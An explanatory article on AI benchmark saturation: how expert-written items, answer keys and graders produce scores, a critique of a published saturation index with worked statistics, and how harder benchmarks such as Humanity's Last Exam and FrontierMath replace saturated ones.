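# Benchmark saturation and the shrinking pool of qualified human graders

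## What is an AI benchmark, and which people does it depend on?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers and outside evaluators use to compare AI models. Each question or task in a benchmark is called an item. Most current benchmarks test large language models, which take in text and produce text. Many also test agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Companies quote benchmark scores when they release a model. The scores also guide deployment decisions and inform regulation, as Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues point out in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026).

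A benchmark serves these purposes only while better models score visibly higher on it. If a teacher gives seventeen-year-olds a times-table quiz, nearly everyone gets 19 or 20 out of 20. The marks don't show who is good at mathematics, because anyone who dropped a point was probably just careless. The same thing happens to AI benchmarks as models improve. A benchmark reaches saturation when the best models score near its ceiling, the highest score it allows in practice, and it no longer reliably tells them apart. The ceiling can be below 100%. For example, if the teacher's answer sheet has one product wrong, a pupil who knows every table gets 19.

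Developers usually respond to saturation by building a harder benchmark. People then have to write the harder questions and know the answers, and for some tasks people also have to read each model's output.

### From a question to a score

*FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at OpenAI built a science benchmark, in enough detail to follow a question from its author to the published score. One of the benchmark's two parts consists of short-answer questions in the style of the international science olympiads, which are contests for secondary-school students. The team worked with 42 former medallists and national team coaches to create these questions.

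One of the biology questions describes an experiment on human cells. Researchers treat the cells with a drug that blocks a particular enzyme, then find that the RNA made from a certain gene is shorter than the gene's sequence predicts. When they add a second drug, most of the RNA is the predicted length. The model has to name the main process driving the gene's alternative splicing, the cutting and joining by which a cell makes different RNA versions from one gene. The answer key, the stored correct answer used to mark responses, is "RNA polymerase elongation rate," the speed at which the copying enzyme moves along the gene.

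An author submits such a question with its answer and a full worked solution. The team tries the question on OpenAI's own models, and if a model gets it right, the author has to change it. At least one other expert in the field then reads the question, the answer and the solution. If the author and reviewer disagree, they reach a consensus or drop the question. Experts in each field then review all the remaining questions once more. The team picked 100 of more than 500 olympiad questions to publish.

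It kept the other questions hidden to watch for contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes benchmark questions or their answers. A contaminated model can repeat an answer it could not have worked out. If a model does much better on the published questions than on the hidden ones, contamination is a likely reason.

Evaluators run a model on a benchmark using a harness, which is the software, tools and settings for the run. The choice of harness affects scores a good deal on some benchmarks and hardly at all on others. *Why benchmarking is hard*, an article by Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks, gives measurements of both. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, one model's average score ranged from 74% to 80% with different prompts and settings, a difference that could be due to chance with so few questions. On SWE-bench Verified,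 where agents repair software, changing the program that operates the agent made a difference of up to 11% for one model and up to 15% for another.

Wang and colleagues marked responses to the olympiad questions with a model grader, an AI model that checks whether a model's response is equivalent to the answer key. A model's output varies from one attempt to the next, so the team averaged the results of 20 independent trials. GPT-5.2 scored highest of the models they tested, at 77%. Readers of a model announcement usually see only a final score like this one.

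### How evaluators mark a response

The biology question is closed-ended, meaning that it has one correct answer and is marked by comparing the response with the key. Multiple choice is the simplest case, since a short program can find the letter the model chose. The comparison can still go wrong over small details. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, the company's model Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on a benchmark called CORE-Bench. A researcher then found several faults, including a marking rule that rejected "96.12" because the key had "96.124991…". With the faults fixed and a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%.

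Coding benchmarks use automatic tests instead of a stored answer, because a programmer can fix the same fault in many ways. The items in SWE-bench Verified are real problems that users reported in popular Python projects. The model edits the project's code, and the harness then runs the project's test suite. The model passes only if the tests that used to fail now pass and those that used to pass still do. The code can be graded without anyone reading it, but only if people have written tests that reject bad fixes and accept good ones.

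An open-ended item has more acceptable responses than an answer key or test suite can cover. One way to mark such items is with a rubric, a written list of criteria. The other part of FrontierScience contains research problems, each with a rubric worth ten points. For a problem about waves in a plasma, the rubric gives one point for restricting the analysis to the first two harmonics and further points for particular formulas along the way. Wang and colleagues count seven points as a success, and GPT-5.2 reached that mark in 25% of attempts.

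Grading with a rubric and grading with an answer key can lead to opposite results for the same work. Under a rubric, a student may earn credit for setting a problem up correctly despite a wrong final value, or earn little for a right-looking answer that the derivation does not support. *ScienceArena* (2026), which takes its questions from recent science olympiads, keeps the contests' own marking schemes for this reason.

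Evaluators can also skip the list of criteria and ask people which of two responses they prefer. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) distinguishes large public votes from expert annotation. Votes are cheap, but voters may favour long or confident responses over accurate ones. Experts give the best judgements in specialised fields, but they are too expensive and slow for continuous testing.

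The choice of marking method also affects which subjects a benchmark covers. Wang and colleagues put more physics and chemistry than biology into their olympiad set because questions in those two fields more easily end in a number or an expression. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of government evaluators, warns more generally in its *Best Practice* guidance (2026) that once evaluators decide to automate marking, they tend to measure what a machine can score, which may not be what they set out to measure.

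### Four jobs for people

People do four separate jobs in all this, and a shortage in one of them need not mean a shortage in the others.

- Writing items. For the research part of FrontierScience, 45 scientists, from doctoral candidates to professors, wrote problems drawn from their own specialities. Each problem should take a researcher at least three to five hours.
- Establishing the answer key. The author proposes an answer, and other experts confirm or dispute it. For code this job means settling the tests, and for open-ended items the rubric. Anthropic offers a rule of thumb for a sound item: two experts, working independently, would reach the same verdict on whether a response passes.
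- Grading open-ended responses. A grader is a person who judges whether a response is correct or good. In *ScienceArena*, two experts for each exam marked the models' answers together and settled the score on each part of the rubric.
- Providing human baselines. A human baseline is the score, or the time, of people who attempt the same items. It helps a reader tell whether 10% on a hard benchmark is a strong result or a poor one.

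Benchmark builders often skip the human baseline. Akhtar and colleagues leave human baselines out of their definition of saturation because they are often unavailable or inconsistently measured. Wang and colleagues collected none, and note that such specialised questions may need several experts in exactly the right speciality to reach a consensus. Question writers already know the answers to their own questions, so a baseline requires additional experts who have not seen them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capability, asks developers to report the number of participants, how they were recruited and the test conditions, or to explain why a human comparison would not be appropriate or feasible.

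### Experts once, or experts for every model

A closed-ended benchmark needs experts while it is being built. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* describes a very large effort, with nearly 1,000 question contributors and a corps of reviewers with graduate degrees. Once the answer key was in place, a model grader could mark any new model against it at low cost. Unless someone finds an error in the key, testing the hundredth model takes no more expert time than testing the second.

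Open-ended work is more expensive to grade, because every new model produces responses that nobody has seen before. *GDPval* (2025), by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, for example, tests models on office work from 44 occupations. The items resemble requests that professionals receive on the job, and the responses are finished documents, spreadsheets or slides. For each request, graders from the same occupation compared a model's work with a baseline produced by a human professional, without being told which was which.

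The published subset has 220 tasks. Each model produced three responses to each task, and three graders judged each response, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. A comparison took over an hour on average, so testing one model would take about 2,000 hours, or a full working year for one professional, if comparisons were done one at a time. The true figure may have been lower, since graders could rank several pieces of work in one sitting, but they have new documents to read for each new model. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, a podcast discussion among people who build benchmarks, the engineer Tom Adamczewski says that human grading would once have been "ludicrous" for a benchmark with a thousand or so items, because human time costs too much. He thinks it may make more sense now that some benchmarks consist of a handful of very large tasks.

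Model graders reduce this expense. Wang and colleagues used a model with the ten-point rubrics to score research answers without human experts. They concede that this is less objective than matching answers to a known number and depends on how capable the grading model is. People still have a role in checking the graders. The government evaluators' guidance is that anyone who automates marking should check it against human judgements on a representative sample. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), a survey of language-technology papers from 2023 to 2025, found a rapid shift towards using human judgements for this purpose.

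### Solving a problem and checking a solution

How much expertise all this takes depends partly on the gap between solving a problem, which means finding an answer, and checking a solution, which means deciding whether an answer someone else proposes is right. For example, a person without a calculator may have to try two dozen primes to find the two whole numbers greater than one that multiply to give 8,633. If told that the answer is 89 and 97, the same person needs only one multiplication to check it.

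Some benchmark builders look for problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. Anthropic cites BrowseComp, in which agents search the web for obscure facts. Epoch AI has gone further with a set of mathematical problems that no one had solved when it chose them. The mathematician who contributes a problem also supplies a program that can verify a solution, so the benchmark doesn't need a known answer. Such problems are scarce because they must be unsolved, interesting and checkable by machine. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch's benchmarking, says the bottleneck is coming up with ideas for them.

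Patwardhan and colleagues provide a rough measure of the gap between doing professional work and checking it. Their tasks took an expert seven hours on average to complete and somewhat over one hour to grade. The grading figure probably understates the time needed for checking a little, because graders only had to say whether the model's version or a finished human version was better, which is less work than certifying that a document contains no serious error.

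Checking an answer is sometimes as hard as producing it. In the biology question, a reviewer cannot tell from the phrase "RNA polymerase elongation rate" alone whether it is correct, and one who does not trust the key has to reason through the experiment as a contestant would. With a trusted key, anyone who can read can mark the response, because the author and the reviewers did the hard work of checking in advance.

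With mathematical proofs, the work is in the grading, because a grader has to follow the justification line by line. According to Burnham, two judges mark every solution at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They start from extensive rubrics, revise them as unexpected approaches turn up, and argue over the score. A long research report can be even harder to grade, because experts may disagree about whether it is complete, and its sources keep changing. To find what the report left out, a grader may have to redo much of the research.

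## When is a benchmark saturated, and how common is it?

Researchers use "saturated" to mean several things. Some call a benchmark saturated when models reach human performance, others when scores reach a fixed threshold. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), a statistical study of model scores from 2020 to 2025, sets the threshold at 90% and also counts a benchmark as saturated when models from the same period no longer differ in their scores.

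A benchmark can be saturated by one of these criteria and not by another. Models can pass human level and keep improving, so their scores still rank them. If 15% of the answers in the key are wrong, the highest achievable score is about 85%, and no model will reach the 90% mark. With 10,000 sound items, the gap between scores of 92% and 95% is much too large to be due to chance, even though both are above 90%.

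Akhtar and colleagues instead call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are so close that the gaps could be chance, and the top score is approaching the benchmark's ceiling. If only the first condition holds, they call the benchmark stagnant. Suppose the teacher with the times-table quiz now gives the same class a university algebra paper, and everyone scores between 4% and 7%. The marks again don't show who is best at mathematics, but there is plenty of room for higher scores, and a pupil who learned algebra would stand out. Akhtar and colleagues cite ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles on coloured grids, as a benchmark whose stagnation ended with a technical breakthrough.

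The distinction matters because a saturated benchmark needs a successor, while a stagnant one may only need better models or more items. The two can be hard to tell apart, since few developers know the ceiling of their own benchmark. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) collected scores that companies had published up to March 2026. The top five coding models all scored roughly 80% on SWE-bench Verified, within 1.3 points of each other. Whether that is stagnation or saturation depends on how many of the unsolved tasks have faulty tests that no model could legitimately pass. The same five models' scores spanned 9.1 points on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, so the models were not interchangeable in general.

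### Turning a leaderboard into an index

Akhtar and colleagues wanted a measure of saturation that anyone could recompute from a public leaderboard. They compare the gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models' scores with the gap that chance could produce.

The standard error is the usual measure of chance variation in a score. It describes how far the score would typically move if the developers had drawn a different set of similar questions. For a model that gets a proportion *s* of *n* items right, it is √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*). Akhtar and colleagues replace *n* in this formula with its square root, which they call the effective test size, because they don't want the result to depend too strongly on the number of items.

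Take a benchmark with 1,000 items, on which the best model scores 92% and the fifth 90%. The calculation then has five steps:

1. The gap is 2 points, or 0.02.
2. The effective test size is √1,000, or about 31.6.
3. The standard error of the gap combines the errors of the two scores: √(0.92 × 0.08/31.6 + 0.90 × 0.10/31.6), which is about 0.072, or 7.2 points.
4. Dividing the gap by its standard error gives the normalised gap, *R* = 2/7.2 = 0.28.
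5. The saturation index is exp(−*R*²), which here is about 0.93.

The index runs from 0 to 1. It equals 1 when the first and fifth models tie, and falls towards 0 as the gap between them grows. Akhtar and colleagues divide it into five bands: very low (below 0.01), low (up to 0.3), moderate (up to 0.7), high (up to 0.9) and very high. The example benchmark is in the very high band.

### How far to trust the index

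That verdict depends heavily on the square root. With all 1,000 items in the formula, the standard error of the gap is 1.3 points instead of 7.2, *R* rises to 1.56, and the index drops to 0.09, which is in the low band. The benchmark moves from one end of the scale almost to the other, even though the answers are the same.

The low figure is also misleading, because it implies that the benchmark is not saturated even though the first and fifth models are statistically indistinguishable, which is Akhtar and colleagues' first condition for saturation. The gap between the two models is 1.56 standard errors. Statisticians conventionally require at least 1.96 for significance at the 95% level, because two equally good models would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time.

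Part of the problem is the last step, the function exp(−*R*²), which falls so steeply that a gap of 1.96 standard errors already has an index of 0.02. Almost the whole range of the index, from 0.02 to 1, therefore covers gaps that fail the significance test. The small effective test size compensates by making every gap look smaller, but it overcompensates for large benchmarks.

Akhtar and colleagues publish worked figures for five benchmarks. The table sets them beside the same gaps recalculated with the full number of items.

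| Benchmark | Items | Gap, first to fifth (points) | Published index | Gap in standard errors, as published | Gap in standard errors, all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 1.4 |
| LiveBench (regularly renewed questions) | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 2.9 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 4.2 |
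| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | 1.23 | 8.7 |

On MATH-500, the top model solved 496 of the 500 problems and the fifth solved 491, a difference that could be luck on either calculation. LiveCodeBench is harder to classify because the two calculations give different results. Its index of 0.77 puts it in the high band, but using all its items in the formula gives a gap of 2.9 standard errors, which would normally count as a real difference. This discrepancy can occur on any benchmark with more than about 120 items.

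Akhtar and colleagues report a gap of 11.4 points among the top five models on Humanity's Last Exam, or only 1.23 standard errors. Under a strict reading of their significance test, those models are indistinguishable. They sensibly don't read it that way, and cite the benchmark as one that still separated the leading models when they collected their scores.

Shrinking the test size can be justified when items come in related groups, such as several questions about one passage, because a model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) measured this effect on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for the groups tripled the standard error, as if the test had about 1,000 independent questions. Taking the square root would reduce the 9,622 questions to 98, a far larger reduction than even Miller's most extreme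 case would justify.

The index also leaves out the second condition in the definition, because Akhtar and colleagues don't estimate the ceiling separately. They use the best score so far in its place, so the best model always counts as being at the ceiling. As a result, LiveBench had the highest index of the five, 0.99, although its top models scored about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues describe this as stagnation in their discussion, but the index doesn't distinguish it from a benchmark where models have reached the actual ceiling.

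### Comparing models item by item

All these calculations treat the two models as if they had answered different sets of questions, but AI models are nearly always tested on the same set. With different sets, a ten-point gap could arise because one model got harder questions. Using the same set rules that out, so the same gap is stronger evidence that one model is better.

To see how much this helps, go back to the models with 92% and 90% on 1,000 items. The items that both get right, or both get wrong, say nothing about which is better. Only the disagreements count. Here are two ways in which the same pair of scores could arise:

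| | Both right | Both wrong | Only the 92% model right | Only the 90% model right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated successes | 828 | 8 | 92 | 72 |
| Similar successes | 890 | 70 | 30 | 10 |

If the two models' successes are unrelated, only one model is right on 164 items, and the better model is right on 92 of those. Chance alone would often produce a split that uneven. If the models tend to succeed on the same items, only one is right on just 40 items, and the better model is right on 30 of those, which would very rarely happen by chance. The gap is 2 points in both cases, but it is 1.56 standard errors in the first and about 3.2 in the second.

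Statisticians call this a paired comparison. In Miller's formulation, the analyst subtracts one model's score from the other's on every item and calculates the standard error from how much those differences vary. The more the two models tend to succeed and fail on the same items, the smaller the standard error. If their item scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance (the square of the standard error).

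In practice, the same items do tend to be hard for different models. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the standard error of a paired difference is usually about as large as that of a single model's score. For the example benchmark, this would be roughly 0.9 points, so the 2-point gap would be about 2.2 standard errors. The gap would then pass the usual significance test, which it fails under the unpaired calculation.

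Evaluators can also detect smaller differences by running each model several times. Wang found that the variation between a model's attempts typically adds more noise than the choice of questions does, and that averaging over many attempts removes most of this variation. On HumanEval, a set of 164 small programming problems, two models scoring about 50% have to be 11 points apart for an unpaired comparison to distinguish them. Pairing reduces the required gap to 8 points, and combining pairing with averaging reduces it to between 2 and 4.

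A benchmark that looks saturated on a leaderboard may therefore still be able to rank the leading models. But a paired comparison needs results for each question, and a leaderboard that lists only overall scores doesn't provide them. Akhtar and colleagues had to work from overall scores, so they used the less sensitive method. Wang recommends that leaderboard maintainers publish results for every question, as some already do.

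Pairing doesn't always change which differences are significant, though. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) compared six small open models on 1,497 shared questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subject areas. Pairing reduced the standard errors from about 1.6 points to 1.3, but five of the fifteen pairs of models differed significantly with or without it.

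Only three of those five remained significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. Comparing enough equally good models will produce some "significant" gap by luck. In a simulation with four identical models, Mandujano Reyes found at least one false difference 19% of the time, instead of the 5% the test is supposed to allow. The same problem affects comparisons within a top five, which contains ten pairs, and especially the comparison between first and fifth, which are always the furthest apart. LiveCodeBench's gap of 2.9 standard errors would barely remain significant after a standard correction for ten pairs.

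Statistical methods can't do much to make a very small benchmark more precise. Wang points out that leading tests of agents often have fewer than 1,000 tasks, and that Terminal-Bench, where agents work at a command line, has fewer than 100. With 100 tasks and scores around 80%, two models must differ by about 11 points for an unpaired comparison to be statistically significant. A benchmark of that size may be unable to separate models of similar ability as soon as it is released, before models improve.

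Wang accepts that difficulty can make up for a small number of tasks for a first success on something like a famous open problem. Nobody solves such a problem by guessing, so a sample of one is quite convincing. But a test that everyone is expected to fail usually yields no information, and once several models solve some of the tasks, the differences between them are subject to chance as usual.

### What the survey of 60 benchmarks found

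Akhtar and colleagues applied their index to 60 benchmarks. To find them, they reviewed 61 model reports that major developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, published between January 2022 and November 2025. The reports used 190 different benchmarks. A search of highly cited papers added two more.

The team kept text-only benchmarks with public documentation, a clear scoring procedure and enough leaderboard data. Benchmarks from the developers' reports also had to appear in at least five of those reports. The team then added some benchmarks to fill gaps, for example in languages other than English. Twenty-three researchers recorded each benchmark's properties, such as its age, size, answer format and who wrote the items. A second person reviewed every entry, and the team then checked the whole set for consistency.

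Errors could still get through. A sample entry in the paper lists GPQA Diamond with 564 items, but it has 198. The error makes little difference here, because the index is in the high band either way, at about 0.80 with the wrong count and 0.88 with the right one.

Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of 0.7 or above, including 14 at 0.9 or above. This is the best available evidence that benchmarks commonly lose their power to rank the leading models. But it is imprecise to say that nearly half are saturated, because the 29 include stagnant benchmarks such as LiveBench and at least one, LiveCodeBench, where a standard statistical test would distinguish the first-ranked model from the fifth. The formula also assumes that a score is the proportion of correct answers. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that ratings from head-to-head votes, or marks from a judging model, would need different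 estimates of noise.

The survey favours established benchmarks, because a benchmark needs time to appear in five developers' reports. The additions also mean that the sample isn't a random one of any particular population. Where a leaderboard is out of date, the top five models on it are older ones.

Akhtar and colleagues also looked for properties that go with a high index. Their findings deserve different degrees of confidence.

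**Age.** About 43% of benchmarks released in the previous two years were in the high or very high bands, against 55% of those more than five years old. The average index was 0.51 for the newer group and 0.60 for the older one. The trend with age alone was not statistically significant, but age was one of the two most consistent factors in a regression that considered all the properties together. The authors suspect that years of optimising models against a fixed target push the scores closer together. However, they compared benchmarks of different ages at a single point in time and did not follow any benchmark as it grew older. The 43% figure suggests that many benchmarks reach the high bands within two years.

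Test size was the other consistent factor, with larger benchmarks having lower indices. This is partly because the formula includes the number of items. Going from 100 items to 10,000 cuts the standard error to about a third, which lowers the index even if every model's score stays the same. Writing more items is still sound advice, since larger tests measure small differences better.

Benchmarks written by experts had lower saturation indices than crowdsourced ones of similar age. Several, including ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, still separated the top models after years of use. If this holds up, the benchmarks that last longest are also the ones that need experts, who are scarce, to write them. The evidence is tentative because the crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average, and experts may also have been aiming at harder tasks from the start.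 The survey can't show whether a crowd writing equally hard questions would do as well.

Akhtar and colleagues expected multiple choice and other closed formats to saturate faster, since a model can guess or eliminate options. They found no meaningful difference in saturation between 28 closed-ended and 31 open-ended benchmarks. The two groups were of similar age, which makes this one of the less confounded comparisons in the study. Asking for free-form answers doesn't by itself seem to delay saturation.

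**Hidden test sets.** The study also found no benefit from keeping test items private, and it advises developers not to rely on secrecy. But only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private. If hiding the items halved the risk of saturation, from one in two to one in four, the expected number of saturated benchmarks among the four would fall from two to one, and no statistical test could detect that. The study therefore doesn't show whether hiding items helps prevent saturation. Hiding items also guards against contamination, and it can do that well even when the top scores are bunched together.

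English-only benchmarks had higher saturation indices than multilingual ones, but they were 16 months older on average, which could account for the difference. Citation counts showed no significant link with saturation once the team allowed for age. The full regression accounts for 88% of the variation in the index across the 60 benchmarks used to build it, but this doesn't show how well the same factors would predict saturation in a new benchmark.

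### An earlier survey

Concern about saturation predates today's chatbots. For *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022), Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues collected results for 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing from Papers With Code, a website where researchers recorded their scores.

For benchmarks with enough data, Ott and colleagues plotted the best score over time and used a program to sort the 1,079 curves by shape. The best score rose steadily in 460 of them and stayed flat for a long time before jumping in 241. In the other 378, or 35%, it rose early and then levelled off, a pattern they call "saturation/stagnation".

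They use the double name because a flat curve has at least three possible causes. Models may have reached the ceiling, the technology may be stuck, or researchers may have lost interest and stopped submitting results. We can't tell which from the shape of the curve. Loss of interest is a serious possibility, because only about half of the benchmarks had results from three or more dates. Ott and colleagues also estimate that the website held only about a third of the record-setting results in the literature.

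Ott and colleagues' 35% and Akhtar and colleagues' 48% are based on different measures, so they don't show that saturation has become more common. Ott and colleagues counted curves that had stopped rising, for specialised systems as well as general ones, while Akhtar and colleagues counted benchmarks on which the five best language models had similar scores at one moment. A benchmark could easily be in one group and not the other. Both surveys found the problem in a large minority of the benchmarks they could assess.

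### When saturation is good news

Akhtar and colleagues argue that saturation is neutral in itself. When models' scores converge near a benchmark's ceiling, the benchmark can no longer rank them. But if it is a valid test of a clearly defined ability, those scores can mean that the models have mastered the task. Someone choosing a model for that task can then decide on price or speed.

High scores show that models have an ability only if the items cover that ability well and the models haven't memorised the answers. The average score also doesn't show how mistakes are distributed. A model that scores 97% overall might make its few mistakes at random or fail nearly every question of one kind, and only the second would worry a user who needs that kind answered. Akhtar and colleagues therefore recommend publishing scores for separate skills alongside the total, and reporting the uncertainty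 in the scores.

Akhtar and colleagues worry most about saturated benchmarks with known flaws, because these can lead people to think a question about a model's abilities is settled. They see a particular risk in regulation, where an official list of benchmarks may take longer to revise than the benchmarks take to saturate. Regulators could then be left comparing models on tests that no longer distinguish them.

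## How does a harder benchmark replace a saturated one?

The benchmark that replaces a saturated one usually saturates too. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) call this pattern serial replacement in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of research on AI evaluation and safety.

The replacement starts when developers adopt a new benchmark on which models still do badly, because a rising score is an easy way to show that a new model is better than the last one. They then work on whatever the benchmark measures, which need not involve cheating. A developer can train a model on thousands of similar problems without seeing the test questions, and the model may become much better at that kind of problem. On the podcast about whether benchmarks are doomed, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI says ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles, was so prominent that developers tuned their models for it to some extent. He would keep tests of general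 reasoning fairly secret and low-profile for this reason.

When all the leading developers do this, their scores bunch together near the top. A company gains little by announcing 97% when its rival has 96%, so developers gradually drop the benchmark from their model reports. Meanwhile, other people write harder items. They often test each item on current models and keep it only if the models get it wrong, a method called adversarial filtering.

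### From GLUE to Humanity's Last Exam

Benchmarks of general knowledge grew out of tests of language. GLUE (2018) was a collection of tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and SuperGLUE (2019) was a harder collection of the same kind. MMLU (2020) used multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Phan, Gatti and colleagues noted in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) that the leading models were getting over 90% of these questions right by January 2025.

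Two replacements were already in use by then. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, came out at the end of 2023, and MMLU-Pro followed in 2024 with harder questions than MMLU and controls on the order of the answer options. Burnham considers GPQA a success because it came out before today's reasoning models and, in Burnham's view, wasn't saturated until the winter of 2025. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering. GPQA took a lot of effort to build, and several experts reviewed each question.

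Humanity's Last Exam was a much larger effort. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, organised it. The questions have short, checkable answers, and the organisers wanted it to be the last broad academic exam of that kind that anyone would need to give a model. Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries contributed questions. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author of the paper.

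Each question had to have a single clear answer that a quick web search wouldn't turn up, and a written solution. Many questions require graduate training, while others depend on very narrow knowledge, such as how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. About a quarter are multiple choice, and about one in seven includes an image. The organisers ruled out open-ended questions, matters of opinion and anything related to weapons of mass destruction.

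Before any human review, contributors tried their questions on several leading models, and a question went forward only if the models failed. For multiple-choice questions, the models had to do worse on average than random guessing. If a model got the right answer by faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged the author to change the question, for instance by adding more answer options.

The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, which yielded about 13,000 questions that stumped the models. Reviewers with graduate degrees gave each question one to three reviews and helped its writer improve it. Organisers and expert reviewers then made the final selection. Scale AI first described a public set of 2,700 questions. The organisers invited the public to report problems, and the set described in the paper has 2,500 questions, about one for every 28 attempts. They also kept a separate private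 set.

Among the models in the paper that could handle images, OpenAI's o1 scored highest, at 8.0%. OpenAI's o3-mini got 13.4% on the text-only questions. Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025. *Humanity's Last Exam*, an online summary of results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, gives 56.8% for reasoning alone and 64.7% with web search, code execution and other tools. The latest high score, 74.2% with tools, comes from *Claude Fable 5.2*, which Anthropic published in November 2026.

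Tools account for some of the rise from 8% to 74.2%, since o1 had none. They raised Mythos Preview's score by about eight points. A model with web access could also look up the answers, so Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the benchmark and used another model to check the transcripts for signs of copying.

Humanity's Last Exam can still distinguish between models, so in that sense it is not yet saturated. The other three models with scores in Anthropic's comparison got between 57.2% and 67.7%, and on 2,500 questions a six-point gap is far too large to be due to chance. The room left for improvement above 74.2% depends on how many answers in the key are wrong.

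### Why the first scores are so low

Adversarial filtering accounts for another part of the rise. Suppose a team has 1,000 candidate questions and throws out those that a single model answers correctly on its first attempt. If the model always gets 200 right, gets another 200 right half the time, and can't do the other 600, the team throws out about 300 questions, or 30%.

That leaves 700 questions, 600 that the model can't do and 100 on which it was unlucky. If the team runs the model again on these 700, the model will get about 50 right, so its score will drop from 30% to 7% even though the model hasn't changed.

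A second model might also have scored 30% on the original 1,000 questions, but with successes unrelated to the first model's. Because the team didn't use it for filtering, it would still get about 30% of the remaining 700 right. A leaderboard would then show 7% for the first model and 30% for the second, even though they are equally good.

Real models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, so the distortion is usually smaller than this. Phan and colleagues also tested models they had not used for filtering, and every model in their results scored below 14%. The questions were evidently hard for models in general. Still, they describe the low scores as "partially by design". They attribute the few correct answers largely to inconsistent guessing, and warn that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

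The distortion mostly affects comparisons between the models used for filtering and later models, so it is fairer to measure progress from the first model that had no part in the filtering. The rise from 64.7% for Mythos Preview to 74.2% for Fable 5.2, both with tools, is easier to interpret than the rise from 8%, because both models came out long after the questions were fixed.

A newly filtered benchmark can also be poor at ranking models, because scores cluster near the bottom of the scale instead of the top. On Scale AI's early leaderboard for Humanity's Last Exam, four models with scores from 7.2% to 9.2% shared second place because their margins of error overlapped.

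### From school arithmetic to research mathematics

In 2021 OpenAI released GSM8K, a set of word problems that "a bright middle-school student" should be able to solve. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* reports that the company was excited when its system scored 55%, close to the 60% that a group of children aged nine to twelve had scored. By 2023 the test was easy for OpenAI's best model.

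Developers moved on to competition problems for secondary-school students. MATH (2021) is a large collection of them, and the best models now solve nearly all of MATH-500, the subset discussed earlier. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination, or AIME, has new questions every year, which earlier models can't have seen in training. But there are only 30 of them, so each is worth more than three percentage points. Burnham recalls that o1 saturated some supposedly hard mathematics benchmarks as soon as it came out.

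Epoch AI built FrontierMath to last longer. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, describes its history. More than 60 mathematicians wrote original, unpublished problems, which Epoch released in three tiers in November 2024. The first tier was roughly at the level of olympiads and hard undergraduate work, and the third resembled the research problems a doctoral student meets early on. The leading models solved fewer than 2% of the problems. The mathematician Terence Tao thought AI might not solve the hardest ones for several years.

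Reasoning models improved so quickly that Epoch added a fourth tier in July 2025. Professors and postdoctoral researchers each spent several weeks on a research project, then condensed the result into a problem whose answer a computer could check. The best score at launch was about 5%, and Epoch wrote that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

Scores on Tier 4 then climbed with each generation of models. GPT-5 Pro solved 6 of the 48 private problems, or 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* reports 19% for Gemini 3 Pro and 31% for GPT-5.2 Pro. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that Epoch corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed 7 in June 2026, so later scores aren't strictly comparable with earlier ones. On the corrected version, GPT-5.5 reached about 75%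 and Claude Fable 5 reached 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Fable 5 also scored 87% on the first three tiers.

In September 2026, The Next Web (2026) reported OpenAI's figure of 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra on Tier 4, or 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch now keeps private. Astra also solved the one problem that no model had solved before, and Epoch declared Tier 4 saturated. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote that problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was close to his own.

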